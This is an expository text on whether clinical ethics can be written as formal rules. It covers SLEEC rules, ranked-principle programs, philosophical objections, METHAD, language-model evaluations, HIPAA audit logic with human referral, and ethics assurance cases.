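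The nesting follows a translation of SLEEC rules into ordinary logic by Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*. If C stands for a condition and O for a required response, a rule with two exceptions becomes three statements:

C₀ ∧ ¬C₁ → O₀

C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ → O₁

C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ → O₂

The ALMI rules use a different convention, in which the last exception whose condition is true takes effect even if the earlier conditions are false, so the robot would alert a nurse about the chest pain. Both conventions give the same results for the curtain rule, so people could discuss that example without noticing that they read "unless" differently.

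Four computer science researchers who had published on SLEEC rules reviewed the nine rules in interviews. They improved several rules and added one, under which the robot encourages a patient who complains of tiredness while exercising, unless the patient prefers to exercise in silence. But tiredness can be a symptom of low blood sugar, which exercise can cause in people who take insulin. The robot receives glucose readings from the patient's smartwatch, but this rule does not use them. A diabetes nurse would probably have pointed this out.

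The experts disagreed about the reason for an exception to a data-sharing rule. When somebody asks for a patient's training or medical data, the robot shares it unless the patient has not consented or the person asking lacks authorisation. Two experts thought that withholding the data protects the patient's autonomy, whereas another thought that it only meets a legal requirement. De Sanctis and colleagues adopted the legal view and removed autonomy from the principles listed for that exception. This did not change what the robot does, but in a system that ranks principles, the ones listed for an exception could determine the outcome.

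### Ranked principles and a refused transfusion

Drechsler and Plump give each principle a fixed priority in Formal Raising, their approach to AI training. Their illustrative list includes protection of life at 100, avoiding serious harm at 90, autonomy at 70, truthfulness at 50 and privacy at 40. The numbers only rank the principles, so 100 does not mean twice as important as 50. The list also includes a hard rule against discrimination.

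If only one of two actions breaks a hard rule, the program rejects that action. Otherwise, it goes down the list from the highest priority and counts how many principles each action violates at each level. It chooses the action with fewer violations at the first level where the counts differ and ignores all lower levels.

This method produces exceptions without anyone having to write them. Suppose an attacker asks an AI system where someone is. Lying violates truthfulness, but telling the truth endangers a life, so the program chooses the lie. It also reports that the lie violates truthfulness, which a simple exception for lies that save lives might hide.

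The method works less well for a competent adult who is bleeding heavily, understands that she may die, and refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons.

| Principle | Give the transfusion | Respect the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule against discrimination | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Protection of life (100) | Satisfied | Violated |
| Avoiding serious harm (90) | Satisfied | Violated |
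| Autonomy (70) | Violated | Satisfied |

The actions differ at level 100, so the program selects the transfusion without considering autonomy. This goes against settled medical ethics and the law in many countries.

In *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights considered a similar refusal. Rosa Pindo Mulla, a Jehovah's Witness, had registered a written refusal of blood in 2017 and refused again in writing when she went into hospital with severe bleeding in 2018. Doctors transferred her to a hospital in Madrid known for treatment without transfusions. But the doctors there applied to a judge, and she received transfusions during emergency surgery.

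The Court held that Spain had violated her right to private life. According to the judgment's official summary, competent adults are free to decide about treatment, including transfusions. However, Lesseliers (2024) notes that the Court found the violation on procedural grounds. The judge had not received adequate information about her documented refusals, and nobody had properly considered whether she had the capacity to decide. The Court also left countries some freedom over whether and how to make advance refusals legally binding.

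A defender of the priority list could reply that respecting the refusal does not violate the protection of life, because the bleeding, not the doctor, endangers the patient. The list describes this principle as avoiding actions that create substantial danger to life. If the same reasoning applies to serious harm, autonomy is the first principle on which the two actions differ, and the program respects the refusal. But by that reasoning, a doctor who leaves an unconscious patient to bleed to death violates neither the protection of life nor the principle on serious harm. Drechsler and Plump also sketch an emergency rule with a priority of 100, which requires assistance when a life is in danger. If giving blood is the only effective assistance, the program with this rule added would again choose the transfusion.

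### Autonomy as a hard rule

A hospital could instead make autonomy a hard rule, and the program would then reject the transfusion. But if overriding any stated wish counts as violating autonomy, the program would also let a delirious patient pull out his breathing tube. It would let a man with infectious tuberculosis leave isolation, however many people he might infect.

To avoid these results, somebody would have to define the predicate for violating autonomy more narrowly. The definition might exclude overriding a patient who lacks capacity, who refused under pressure, or whose choice endangers others. Drechsler and Plump designed their method so that nobody would have to write such exceptions, but the narrower definition would contain them. People who disagree about whether to treat a patient would then disagree about whether treatment violates the patient's autonomy.

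The European Court of Human Rights dealt with doubtful refusals in a similar way. A refusal of life-saving treatment must be clear, specific and unambiguous, and must represent the patient's current position. If there is doubt, staff must make every reasonable effort to find out what the patient wants. If they still have reasonable grounds for doubt in an emergency, treating the patient does not count as failing to respect her autonomy. The Court limited what counts as violating autonomy without ranking life above autonomy. Staff still have to judge whether their grounds for doubt are reasonable.

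A SLEEC rule could state the exception, such as "when a patient needs blood then give a transfusion unless she has validly refused". This gives the right result for a competent adult who refuses, but someone still has to decide what "validly" means.

### When the program cannot decide

If two actions have the same violations at every level, Drechsler and Plump's program reports that it cannot choose between them. Suppose two patients need the last bed in intensive care. Either choice endangers a life, so if the choices do not differ on anything else on the list, the program can refer the decision to a person. This is an advantage over a program that silently picks the patient whose name comes first in its records, because that choice could look like an ethical judgement.

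The program reports only ties between rules. In the transfusion case it finds a clear winner, so it does not flag the case for help, even though people may disagree strongly about whether life should outrank autonomy.

The program also resolves some ties badly, because it counts the principles an action violates and ignores how many people the action affects. Suppose one option endangers fifty patients, while another endangers one patient and discloses a confidential record. Each counts as one violation of the protection of life. If they also tie on the other principles ranked above privacy, the program compares them on privacy and selects the option that endangers fifty patients. Drechsler and Plump describe their scheme as intentionally simple and suggest that later versions could include thresholds, risk estimates or context-dependent priorities.

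Even when the program chooses badly, its explanation can help people correct it. In the transfusion case, the explanation would identify protection of life as the deciding principle and list the violation of autonomy. A doctor who objected would know which part of the ranking to challenge, and the hospital could change it without rewriting the program. But a new ranking would affect other patients, so the hospital should first test it on past cases, including those of the delirious patient and the man with tuberculosis.

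## Whether moral judgement can be written down as rules

Nearly every faulty formula so far could be repaired, but many repairs created a new problem. The home-care robot's emergency rule, for example, kept needing further conditions. Four philosophical arguments suggest that even more careful drafting would not produce a complete set of rules, though they are much stronger against some clinical rules than others.

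### Old words in new situations

Surgeons must not remove a donor's heart until the donor is dead. Doctors once applied this rule by checking that heartbeat and breathing had stopped for good. In the 1950s, ventilators began to keep blood circulating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working, and the old test could not clearly establish whether these patients were dead. Many countries added a definition based on the brain. More recently, some surgical teams have waited for the heart to stop, declared death, and then restarted circulation in the body but not the brain. Doctors disagree about whether restarting circulation invalidates the declaration.

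Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" for this kind of gap in 1945, as Shapiro and Roberts note in *Open Texture and Analyticity*. Margalit's *Open Texture* summarises the argument that no set of rules can settle how an empirical term applies in all possible situations, because nobody can foresee them all. *The "open texture" of language, vagueness, and context principle* distinguishes open texture from vagueness, which more exact rules can cure. For example, a score for how fully dressed someone is deals with vagueness, but it doesn't help with a garment that nobody had imagined.

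If Waismann is right, nobody can prove that a specification will suit every future case, though it may still suit today's. The same problem arises outside ethics. For example, if a manufacturer sealed vancomycin in tiny capsules of fat, somebody would have to decide whether the drug still inside them counts towards the concentration in the blood.

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, discussed a legal rule banning vehicles from a park, which clearly covers cars but is harder to apply to bicycles and toy cars. Past cases do not settle how to classify these either. Course notes in Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020) point out that a judge who looked only for four wheels and use on land might ban wheelchairs and admit helicopters. Hart thought rules have a core of clear applications surrounded by a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, and that the doubtful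 cases do not make a rule unclear in general.

A hospital might similarly forbid staff to restrain patients without a doctor's approval. Tying a struggling patient's wrists to the bed is in the rule's core, whereas using mittens to stop her from pulling out a feeding tube is in its penumbra. On Hart's view, a program could apply the rule to the clear cases if something identified which cases were clear.

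Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, doubted that even the core cases were settled. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) recounts Fuller's example of a truck "in perfect working order" that serves as a memorial in the park. Fuller held that we cannot tell whether the rule covers the truck without asking what the rule is for. In the hospital, a patient might ask for a strap so she can sit in her wheelchair without sliding out. The strap restrains her physically, but it also gives her more freedom.

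If Fuller is right, a program that reads only the words of a rule could get any case wrong. But in his example the words still seem to give an answer, though one nobody wants. A hospital may accept a few unnecessary calls to a doctor in return for a rule that staff cannot easily argue their way around.

### McDowell on virtue

McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that a kind person can reliably tell what kindness requires, but that nobody can reduce this ability to a code. However carefully someone drew up the rules, applying them mechanically would sooner or later give a result that struck the kind person as wrong. McDowell follows Aristotle, who held that the best generalisations about how to behave are true only for the most part.

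Suppose a nurse normally gives patients their results promptly. She has to tell a man that his cancer has returned, but he learned an hour ago that his brother died. No decision about his treatment is needed before next week, so she waits until tomorrow, though she would tell him if he asked. She could add a bereavement exception to her rule, but another grieving man might prefer to hear all the bad news at once. In McDowell's terms, she sees one fact about the situation as the one that matters. McDowell denies that a ranking of concerns fixed in advance could pick out the right fact every time, so his argument counts directly against programs that rank principles.

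He also denies that good people always weigh reasons against each other. To a courageous person, danger is sometimes no reason at all to run away, because the situation "silences" it. Similarly, if someone offers a doctor money to move a patient up a waiting list, the money should not count as even a slight reason to do so.

McDowell argues that people can judge consistently without a rule, against the objection that they would then only be following their mood. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that he is doing the same thing as before. His earlier answers all fitted the rule as we understand it, but they did not guarantee how he would go on. We trust other people to continue correctly because we share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing. McDowell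 argues that if even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, ethical judgements can be correct without a formula.

This reply defends McDowell's view but does not establish it. Arithmetic also depends on shared understanding, yet computers add reliably, so that dependence cannot be what makes ethics unsuitable for a program. The case against writing morality down as rules rests on McDowell's earlier claim that the rules will always have further exceptions, which he presents as obvious to an unprejudiced reader. It also relies on a demanding idea of virtue, in which real kindness never leads to a wrong act and so includes knowing when fairness matters more. Rules for kindness would be easier to write if kindness were only one reason among several.

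If McDowell is right, no finite specification of "act as a good nurse would" can be correct. His argument does not rule out a correct specification of "never exceed this dose", because that rule is not meant to express a whole moral outlook.

### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, argues that a consideration that favours an act in one case may count against it in another. If a conversation would tell a patient which drug she is taking, that is a reason to have it in ordinary care but a reason against it in a blinded trial, where she has agreed not to know.

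If Dancy is right, a program cannot give each consideration a fixed weight and add up the results. But a formula can allow a reason to change sides. Let *tell* be 1 if the patient learns which drug she is taking, and let *blinded* be 1 if she is in a blinded trial. Both are otherwise 0, and the weights are invented:

score = 2 × tell − 3 × tell × blinded

Under the same formula, the option of telling her scores 2 in ordinary care and −1 in the trial. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue more generally in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that a principle can state when a consideration counts as a reason, and that Dancy's observation therefore does not rule out principles.

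Dancy can reply that these conditions depend on further conditions. If the patient collapses and emergency doctors need to know what she has taken, telling them and her becomes right again. The formula then needs another term, and nothing guarantees that the list of terms will end.

McKeever and Ridge therefore also defend principles that hold by default. A simplified example might be that if something is true about a patient's treatment, that is a reason to tell her, provided that nothing else in the situation explains why it is not a reason. A person can use this principle, but a solver cannot check "nothing else in the situation" without a list of what to look for. A program could treat any exception as absent if it has no record of it, but a robot programmed this way, with no means of registering a head injury, would leave an injured user on the floor. McKeever and Ridge think that people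 with good judgement should aim to spell out the exceptions, but even if they are right that this is possible in principle, a hospital needs the finished list.

### Words that describe and judge at once

Bernard Williams called concepts such as "cruel" and "dignified" thick because they both describe and evaluate. A hospital might require staff to wash patients in a dignified way. Its checklist could include closing the curtain, keeping the patient covered and using their preferred name. A carer could do all of this while discussing his weekend with a colleague as if the patient were not there. The hospital could add an item about conversation, but some patients enjoy hearing staff chat.

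Some philosophers, including McDowell, argue that anyone who did not understand why dignity matters could not predict which new cases people would call dignified. If they are right, no list of neutral, measurable conditions is certain to match "dignified", and Dignified(p, t) remains a judgement-dependent predicate however good the sensors are. Critics reply that a thick concept such as dignity is only a description with approval or disapproval attached, but even on that view someone would still have to find the description.

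A program can still check part of a thick concept such as dignity. Nearly everyone would agree that leaving a patient undressed in a public corridor is undignified, so a rule against it is useful, even though following it does not show that the patient's care was dignified.

### Narrow tasks with few rules

The four arguments are about language or ethics in general, but many clinical tasks are small and repetitive. *Automating Justice* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) describes the Data Use Oversight System, which helps committees decide who may use genetic and health data. The system puts the terms of participants' consent into a standard, machine-readable format, and applicants describe their research on standard forms. Rahimzadeh and colleagues argue that this gives applicants equivalent reviews and lets them predict and challenge refusals.

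A finite set of rules may be enough here because the committee asks the same question each time and people can settle most of the vocabulary in advance. Some cases will still be doubtful, such as whether participants who agreed to "cancer research" also agreed to a study of nausea caused by chemotherapy. A person can decide these as they arise, and a delay seldom harms anyone. The rules may not be enough if people broaden the task. For example, the same terms would be a poor guide to whether a researcher should tell participants about an unexpected genetic risk.

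### How bioethics uses its principles

Hospital ethics committees cannot wait for philosophers to agree. Many of them use four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed in 1979:

- beneficence, or promoting the patient's welfare;
- non-maleficence, or not causing harm;
- respect for the patient's autonomy;
- justice, which includes distributing resources fairly.

Beauchamp and Childress treat each of their principles as binding unless it conflicts with another that matters more in the case at hand. They do not rank the principles, so a committee can use the list to identify what to consider but still has to judge which principle matters more.

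Henry Richardson proposed in 1990 that people resolve many conflicts between norms by making the norms more specific. Suppose a patient with epilepsy keeps driving after a seizure. Her doctor has a duty of confidentiality and a duty to protect other people. The doctor could specify the first duty as "keep patients' confidences, unless a patient who is unfit to drive keeps driving after being urged to stop". British professional guidance takes roughly this form. Specification resembles writing a SLEEC rule with a defeater, but Richardson also expects people to justify each new norm by how well it fits with their other convictions, and to revise it if it fits poorly.

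In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin instead defended a method that begins with cases on which nearly everyone agrees and reasons from them by analogy. Both had worked with a US commission on research ethics, whose members often agreed on what to recommend but gave different reasons. A casuist might start with a bus driver who has seizures and ask whether a surgeon with a trembling hand is similar enough for a colleague to report him. A retired farmer who has seizures but drives only on his own land is probably a different case.

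Casuistry does not need a complete code, but a program that used it would need a measure of similarity between cases. The surgeon resembles the bus driver if we compare the danger to others, but not if we compare how closely colleagues already supervise them. Individual fairness has the same difficulty because it needs a measure of distance between patients.

### METHAD's attempt to score clinical cases

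*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a program developed by researchers in Munich and Cambridge that combines principles with learning from cases. Its user answers 20 questions about a patient and a proposed treatment, such as how likely the treatment is to prolong her life, how it might affect her quality of life, and how willing she is to take risks. METHAD uses four levels of decision-making capacity instead of two. If the patient lacks capacity, the program also asks about any advance directive and how well her representative knows her wishes.

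The answers feed into a network in which some points stand for beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy. At each step, the program updates each point *i* roughly as follows:

new value of i = S( Σ wⱼᵢ × value of j )

Here wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from point *j* to point *i*, which can be negative, and S converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. The program repeats the calculation until the values settle, then gives a recommendation between 0 (strongly against treatment) and 1 (strongly in favour).

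Ethicists helped choose the points and the connections between them, but the program learned how strong each connection should be from 69 cases, most of them from textbooks. It tried many random sets of strengths, combined and altered the best ones, and repeated the process. Where a textbook suggested no answer, the researchers' ethics team specified what a committee would probably decide. The results therefore partly measure agreement with the team's expectations.

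METHAD's output matched these answers in 92% of the cases it was trained on and 75% of new cases. Among the new cases, it matched in 92% of those about refusing treatment but only 60% of those about requests for futile treatment.

At first, when a competent patient refused a highly beneficial treatment, METHAD's score in favour of treating her was 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answer. Meier and colleagues reduced the error by adding training cases in which autonomy was decisive. The episode fits McDowell's idea of silencing, because a valid refusal removes the medical benefit as a reason to override the patient, rather than merely outweighing it. A weighted sum can only approximate this with a large weight, whereas a rule that a competent adult's refusal is final would state it exactly.

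Most published objections concerned what the program learned from and what it left out. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, argue that a program trained only on committees' verdicts can at best match those committees. An AI that reads scans can outperform radiologists because later tests show which patients had cancer, but no such test exists for ethical decisions. Training on many committees might reduce individual lapses, but not mistakes that most committees share. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues also doubt that lessons from textbook cases extend to hard ones, such as whether to give a child months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life. They do think visible weights could help a committee explain why it disagreed with the program.

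Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, point out that many of the inputs are subjective numbers, so two users could get different advice about the same patient. They also object that having no neutral middle value creates a bias towards treatment. Meier and colleagues counted any score of 0.5 or more as approval, so a case at 0.51 looked as settled as one at 0.99, although users would also see the score.

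METHAD also omitted justice, because countries and philosophers disagree about what a fair distribution of resources is. Rahimzadeh and colleagues reject this choice because unequal access to care already affects which patients and treatments such a program would consider. Adding justice would have required a contested definition, but leaving it out meant that METHAD could not help with questions such as who should get the last intensive care bed.

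*Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* reviewed 44 publications on AI tools for clinical ethical decisions and found only one based on empirical research. Most of the publications were about METHAD or an earlier proposal for predicting patients' preferences.

### Language models on clinical-ethics cases

Language models can now discuss a case in ordinary words, without the 20 numerical inputs that METHAD needs. Their errors also differ from METHAD's. *PrinciplismQA* (2025), which tests models on the four principles, found that most did best on autonomy and justice and struggled with beneficence. The models often put fairness or the patient's choice ahead of the best medical outcome. Further training on medical data improved their results on beneficence, so the balance a model strikes between the principles depends partly on its training data.

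Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 60 invented dilemmas, each with a proposed action to answer yes or no. Pairs of models gave the same answer 79% of the time. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.55, which implies about 53% agreement by chance. A small Llama model answered "yes" 17% of the time, compared with 39–44% for the other four. It also gave the same answer every time a case was repeated, so consistency is not evidence of good judgement.

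The study had no reference answers, so it cannot show which model judged best. The typical scenario was only 18 words long, too short to include most of the detail a casuist would want. The models were not the newest available, and later ones may agree more.

Agreement between models can also be misleading. In the study of patient autonomy by Mugu and colleagues, three older models agreed with each other almost as closely as five physicians did (0.73 and 0.77, corrected for chance). But before the researchers improved the prompts, no model came close to that level of agreement with the physicians' majority view. A hospital that treated the three models' agreement as confirmation would often have repeated a shared mistake.

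### Whether language models escape the argument

McDowell describes people learning to judge from a few examples and some accompanying discussion, without anyone stating a universal principle. Language models also learn from examples, though far more of them, so the argument that nobody can write the rules down does not show that a model must judge badly. A model is still a program with fixed numbers, but nobody can read those numbers as moral principles. McDowell denies that people could formulate a code for moral judgement, but he accepts that a physical mechanism may underlie what they do.

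His example of the pupil is more troubling when applied to models. A model may get many test cases right and still treat the next one differently, as when Gemini changed its answer about a child's operation after the researchers reworded the question. People can diverge unexpectedly too, but McDowell thinks our confidence in each other rests on shared human nature and ways of life. *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* argues that a model cannot acquire the moral knowledge it needs, because that knowledge comes from relationships and social experience. Models do learn from a huge written record of such experience, so testing is part of how we find out how much the lack of direct experience limits their answers. But if we cannot assume that a model shares our sense of which cases are similar, we have to rely more on tests than we do when judging a colleague.

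Even if the answers were accurate, it would also be unclear who is responsible for them. *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine* argues that the legitimacy of a clinical judgement depends partly on who makes it and whether they accept responsibility for the outcome.

A model's flexibility does not provide a formal proof that its judgements are correct. As with the classifier for distress, a verifier would need a formula that gives the correct answer in every case. McDowell's view implies that nobody can write that formula, but if somebody did, a hospital could use it to check decisions directly, whether a model or a doctor made them.

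## Dividing the work between automatic checks and people

Even if nobody can write a formula that settles every case, a program can settle part of a case and pass the rest to a person. To do so, it must be able to report that it cannot determine the answer. The consent formulas of Adedeji and colleagues do not allow that result, but an earlier method for auditing hospitals does.

The method concerns the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, a US law that limits when hospitals, insurers and some other organisations may disclose health information. *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) expresses the rule's disclosure clauses as formulas. As in the logic of contextual integrity, a disclosure complies if at least one permitting clause covers it and it meets every restricting clause that applies. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving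 Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm that checks such formulas against a hospital's log.

### How the audit method works

Garg and colleagues distinguish objective predicates, which a program can decide from records, from subjective ones, which need a person. Whether someone is the patient's doctor is an objective predicate. They use "subjective" more broadly than it is used elsewhere in this reference, to include questions that people would readily agree on but that a program can't decide from machine-readable records, such as whether a letter in ordinary prose contains a patient's medical history. A language model could now make a good attempt at that question, though with some errors.

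Given the log, each condition is true, false or unknown. The algorithm, called "reduce", replaces the known conditions with their values and keeps the unknown ones. Simple rules then shorten the result. For example, "true and X" becomes X, and "false and X" becomes false.

In one of the researchers' examples, a patient who requests her own information must receive it from the records department at the earliest feasible time, and within 30 days. Alice requests her medical record on day 3, and Bob replies on day 11. The software can confirm that Alice made a request, that Bob works in the records department and that he met the deadline. It leaves three questions for an auditor:

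- Did Bob's message contain Alice's medical record?
- Was it infeasible to reply on day 3?
- Was it infeasible to reply on day 7?

It picks out day 7 only because the log has an entry for that day. If Bob could have replied on day 8 but the log has no entry for that day, the auditor will not see a question about it.

A rule about every message a hospital might send covers infinitely many cases. The algorithm therefore looks up the messages in the log, checks the rule for each, and keeps a version of the rule for messages that may appear later. Garg and colleagues proved that the algorithm always finishes, that the shorter formula it produces is equivalent to the original however the log grows, and that this formula contains no condition the log had already settled.

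These proofs assume that new entries only fill gaps. If a clerk discovers that Bob left the records department before day 11, an answer the software treated as final was wrong, and somebody has to rerun the audit.

### A disclosure to the police

One HIPAA clause lets a hospital disclose a dead patient's health information to the police to alert them to the death, if the hospital suspects that the death resulted from a crime. Datta, Blocki and colleagues use this clause in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy* to show why software cannot fully enforce the law.

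Suppose a man dies in hospital from a head injury, and a doctor sends a summary of his injuries to a police officer. In a simplified version of the clause, hospital *h* may send message *m* about patient *q* to recipient *r* if

Hospital(h) ∧ Police(r) ∧ HealthInfo(m, q) ∧ Died(q) ∧ ToAlert(m) ∧ SuspectsCrime(h, q)

The staff directory and the officer's registered address settle the first two conditions. The label on the message settles the third, and the patient's record settles the fourth. All four are true, so they drop out and leave

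ToAlert(m) ∧ SuspectsCrime(h, q)

An auditor now has to find out why the doctor sent the summary and what the hospital suspected at the time, not whether there was a crime. If the doctor had noted that the bruises did not fit the family's account of a fall, the auditor would probably accept the disclosure even if the police later found that the man had fallen.

If the recipient had been a journalist, Police(r) would be false, making the whole formula false, and nobody would need to ask what the hospital suspected. The disclosure would not necessarily be a violation, because another clause might permit it. The auditor could also skip the question about suspicion if the log showed that another clause permitted the message to the police and no restricting clause remained unresolved.

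The researchers' own formula for this clause also has six conditions, though it may divide the clause differently. By their count, software could settle four of the six.

### What share the software can settle

The formulas for the 84 disclosure clauses contain 881 conditions, of which 303 (34%) are objective. Garg and colleagues estimate that modest design work, such as standard message formats, would let software settle another 402, raising the share it can settle to 80%. Many of those 402 would depend on labels that senders attach to messages, and the researchers acknowledge that the labels may be inaccurate.

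The 80% is a share of the conditions in the law, not of real disclosures. The researchers had no data on how often hospitals rely on each clause. Nor is it the share of cases that software could finish, because a single condition that software can't settle requires a person. Software could settle every condition in only 17 of the 84 clauses. The clause that permits disclosures for another provider's treatment must be among the most heavily used, and one of its four conditions would still need a person. If an auditor had to check that condition for every referral letter, the method would save little work.

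Datta and colleagues used the algorithm to check simulated logs against the whole Privacy Rule, and they report that it scaled to realistic logs. This is good evidence about computing time, but how much time the method saves an auditor depends on how many questions real logs leave unanswered.

### Three verdicts instead of two

The same approach could work for other ethical rules. A system would report "complies" if the remaining formula is true, "violates" if it is false, and "needs judgement" if a predicate that depends on judgement could still change the result after the software has settled everything it can.

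Missing facts need separate treatment. Garg and colleagues point out that a log may be incomplete because an event has not happened yet, another site holds the record, or nobody recorded a past event. If a form may be in another hospital's files, the system should request it first and involve a clinician only if a question remains. Getting the facts first might also make clinicians' judgements more consistent, since the HealthBench physicians disagreed more when context was missing.

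Designers can sort the predicates by asking whether competent people who know the same facts could still disagree about whether one is true. If they could, a person should judge it, unless people can agree on a standard in advance, as they do for a maximum dose. Software can probably check the rest. Some predicates need to be split into parts. For "she has validly refused", software can check whether a refusal is on file, but a person has to judge whether it still represents what she wants.

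### When to refer a case and what to record

An open judgement-dependent predicate should always lead to a referral if it could change the verdict. It would also be sensible to refer some cases in which the software has already reached a verdict:

- two sources conflict, such as a patient who says she is calm and a classifier that reports distress;
- the patient, a relative or a member of staff objects;
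- the verdict overrides an important principle, as when the ranked list imposed a transfusion on a competent adult;
- the case belongs to a random sample of automatic verdicts.

The random sample matters because a faulty formula can give the same wrong answer thousands of times without leaving anything open.

Whether a person should review an action before or after it happens depends on whether delaying it or wrongly allowing it would do more harm. Datta and colleagues favour audits after the event for many privacy rules, because software often cannot establish a person's purpose or beliefs when they disclose information. Making a doctor wait for approval before alerting the police could also let evidence disappear. But a study cannot fully undo the intrusion of collecting data without valid consent, so a person should decide before collection begins.

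The reviewer needs to see the open question in plain words, the patient's account, and what will happen after each answer. She also needs the evidence behind the conditions that the software has settled, because she may know that one was settled wrongly. Her record should include her answer, her reasons, the evidence she used, the date, and the version of the rule. The patient should be able to read the reasons and ask somebody else to reconsider, because the word "refused" alone gives him nothing specific to challenge.

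### A patient who wants to rejoin a study

To illustrate the procedure, suppose that a woman with bipolar disorder withdraws from a phone-monitoring study on 3 March and signs a new consent form on 10 June. The original withdrawal formula would block her return, so the study in this example uses the repaired version, which recognises new consent.

| Condition | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The system has collected nothing since 3 March | Study log | True |
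| She signed the current form on 10 June | Consent record | True |
| The form permits the collection of phone activity | Consent record | True |
| She has capacity for this decision | Reviewer | Open |
| She understands what she is agreeing to | Reviewer | Open |
| She is choosing freely | Reviewer | Open |

The verdict is "needs judgement", and the system collects nothing in the meantime. The case goes to Dr Osei, a psychiatrist who does not work on the study. She sees that the patient left because she "felt watched", and that the patient completed the new form at 3.40 in the morning. Being awake at that hour could be a sign of mania, but the patient works nights in a bakery.

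They meet alone on 12 June. The patient explains what her phone will record and who will see it. She also knows that refusing would not affect her treatment. Dr Osei has little doubt about her capacity or understanding.

Her freedom to choose is harder to judge. She lives with her mother, who wants her to rejoin and checks on her several times a day. The patient says she would rather be monitored by her phone than by her mother. Dr Osei decides the choice is free, because the patient has compared two nuisances and her mother has not threatened her. Another psychiatrist might think that someone who agrees in order to escape constant checks is not choosing freely. Dr Osei therefore writes down what the patient said and her own reasons for finding it sufficient.

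The form had no question about data from before 3 March. Dr Osei asks the patient, who says the study must not use it. The decision in the record therefore covers phone activity from 12 June and excludes the older data. Once Dr Osei has entered her answers, the software runs the check again, reports "complies" and allows collection to begin.

If Dr Osei had found that the patient lacked capacity, the study team would have told the patient why and offered her a second assessment or the chance to apply again when she was well. Nobody would have broken a rule, because the system would have collected nothing.

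The study's developers could prove a useful property of this arrangement:

G( Collect(p, f, t) → Approved(p, f, t) )

Approved(*p*, *f*, *t*) is true if an authorised reviewer has recorded an approval for patient *p* that covers field *f* at time *t*, and the patient has not withdrawn since. The proof would show that the system, as modelled, never collects data without such an approval, but not that the reviewer's judgement was right.

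### Ethics assurance cases

A hospital also has to decide whether to use a system at all. It can organise that decision with an assurance case, an argument that divides a claim about a system into smaller claims and links each to evidence. Engineers have mostly used assurance cases for safety. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) uses one to examine the ethics of Dora, an AI agent that telephones patients for routine consultations, such as follow-up after cataract surgery.

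The main claim is that using Dora for its intended purpose is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably object. This depends on the justice claim that benefits, tolerable risks and tolerable limits on autonomy are fairly distributed among patients, clinicians, healthcare providers and the developer. Separate claims cover benefit, harm and autonomy, and a claim about transparency supports them all.

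In a study of cataract follow-up, Dora's recommendations had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 86%, measured against those of an ophthalmologist who did not know Dora's decisions. In routine use, 445 of the 742 patients who completed a call (60%) no longer needed a clinician's appointment. In another study, 170 patients with an average age of 76 rated their likelihood of recommending Dora at a median of 9 out of 10.

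A proof could not include much of this material. The assurance case covers people whom a specification might never mention, and it can include uncertain claims. For example, Dora may relieve clinicians of repetitive calls, but it may also leave them with only the difficult cases and exhaust them sooner. Some patients cannot use Dora because they have a cognitive impairment or do not speak English. They might still benefit from shorter waits if it frees clinicians' time. In one service, the target wait for follow-up fell from six weeks to three or four.

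The main open question is about clinicians' autonomy. Healthcare providers decide whether to adopt Dora, so individual clinicians generally cannot refuse it. Clinicians also have less power to intervene once Dora has received a list of patients. Giving them that power over every call would lose much of the benefit, because Dora can call 80 patients at once. Yet clinicians might be blamed for its mistakes. Kaas and colleagues did not decide whether this limit on autonomy is "undue", partly because clinicians in the National Health Service already follow many procedures that others have chosen. Applying the word "undue" takes as much judgement here as it would in a formula, but readers of the argument can see that the question is unresolved and who would bear the consequences.

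The weakness of an assurance case is that its evidence does not logically prove its main claim. High scores from people who used Dora do not establish that nobody could reasonably object. The results are also preliminary, because they come from four workshops among the researchers themselves, three of whom worked for Dora's developer. Workshops with a wider range of people were still to come.

Even a detailed case can become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

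Proofs and assurance cases work well together. A proof that a monitoring study never collects data without approval could support a claim about patients' autonomy. The case would also need evidence that reviewers have enough time and that patients feel able to refuse.

### Requirements that nobody can verify

Software engineers often learn to revise or remove any requirement that nobody can verify. This is usually good advice, since "a new nurse can order a blood test within a minute" is a more helpful requirement than "the system should be easy to use". But if designers apply the advice to ethics and count only automatic checks as verification, they may drop the requirements that most need a person's attention. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* that much work on responsible AI has concentrated on principles that suit mathematics, such as privacy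 and fairness.

If a designer removed the police clause's condition on suspicion because no program can check it, the remaining conditions would be easier to verify. But, as Datta and colleagues note, the clause would then let a hospital give the police health information about any patient who had died.

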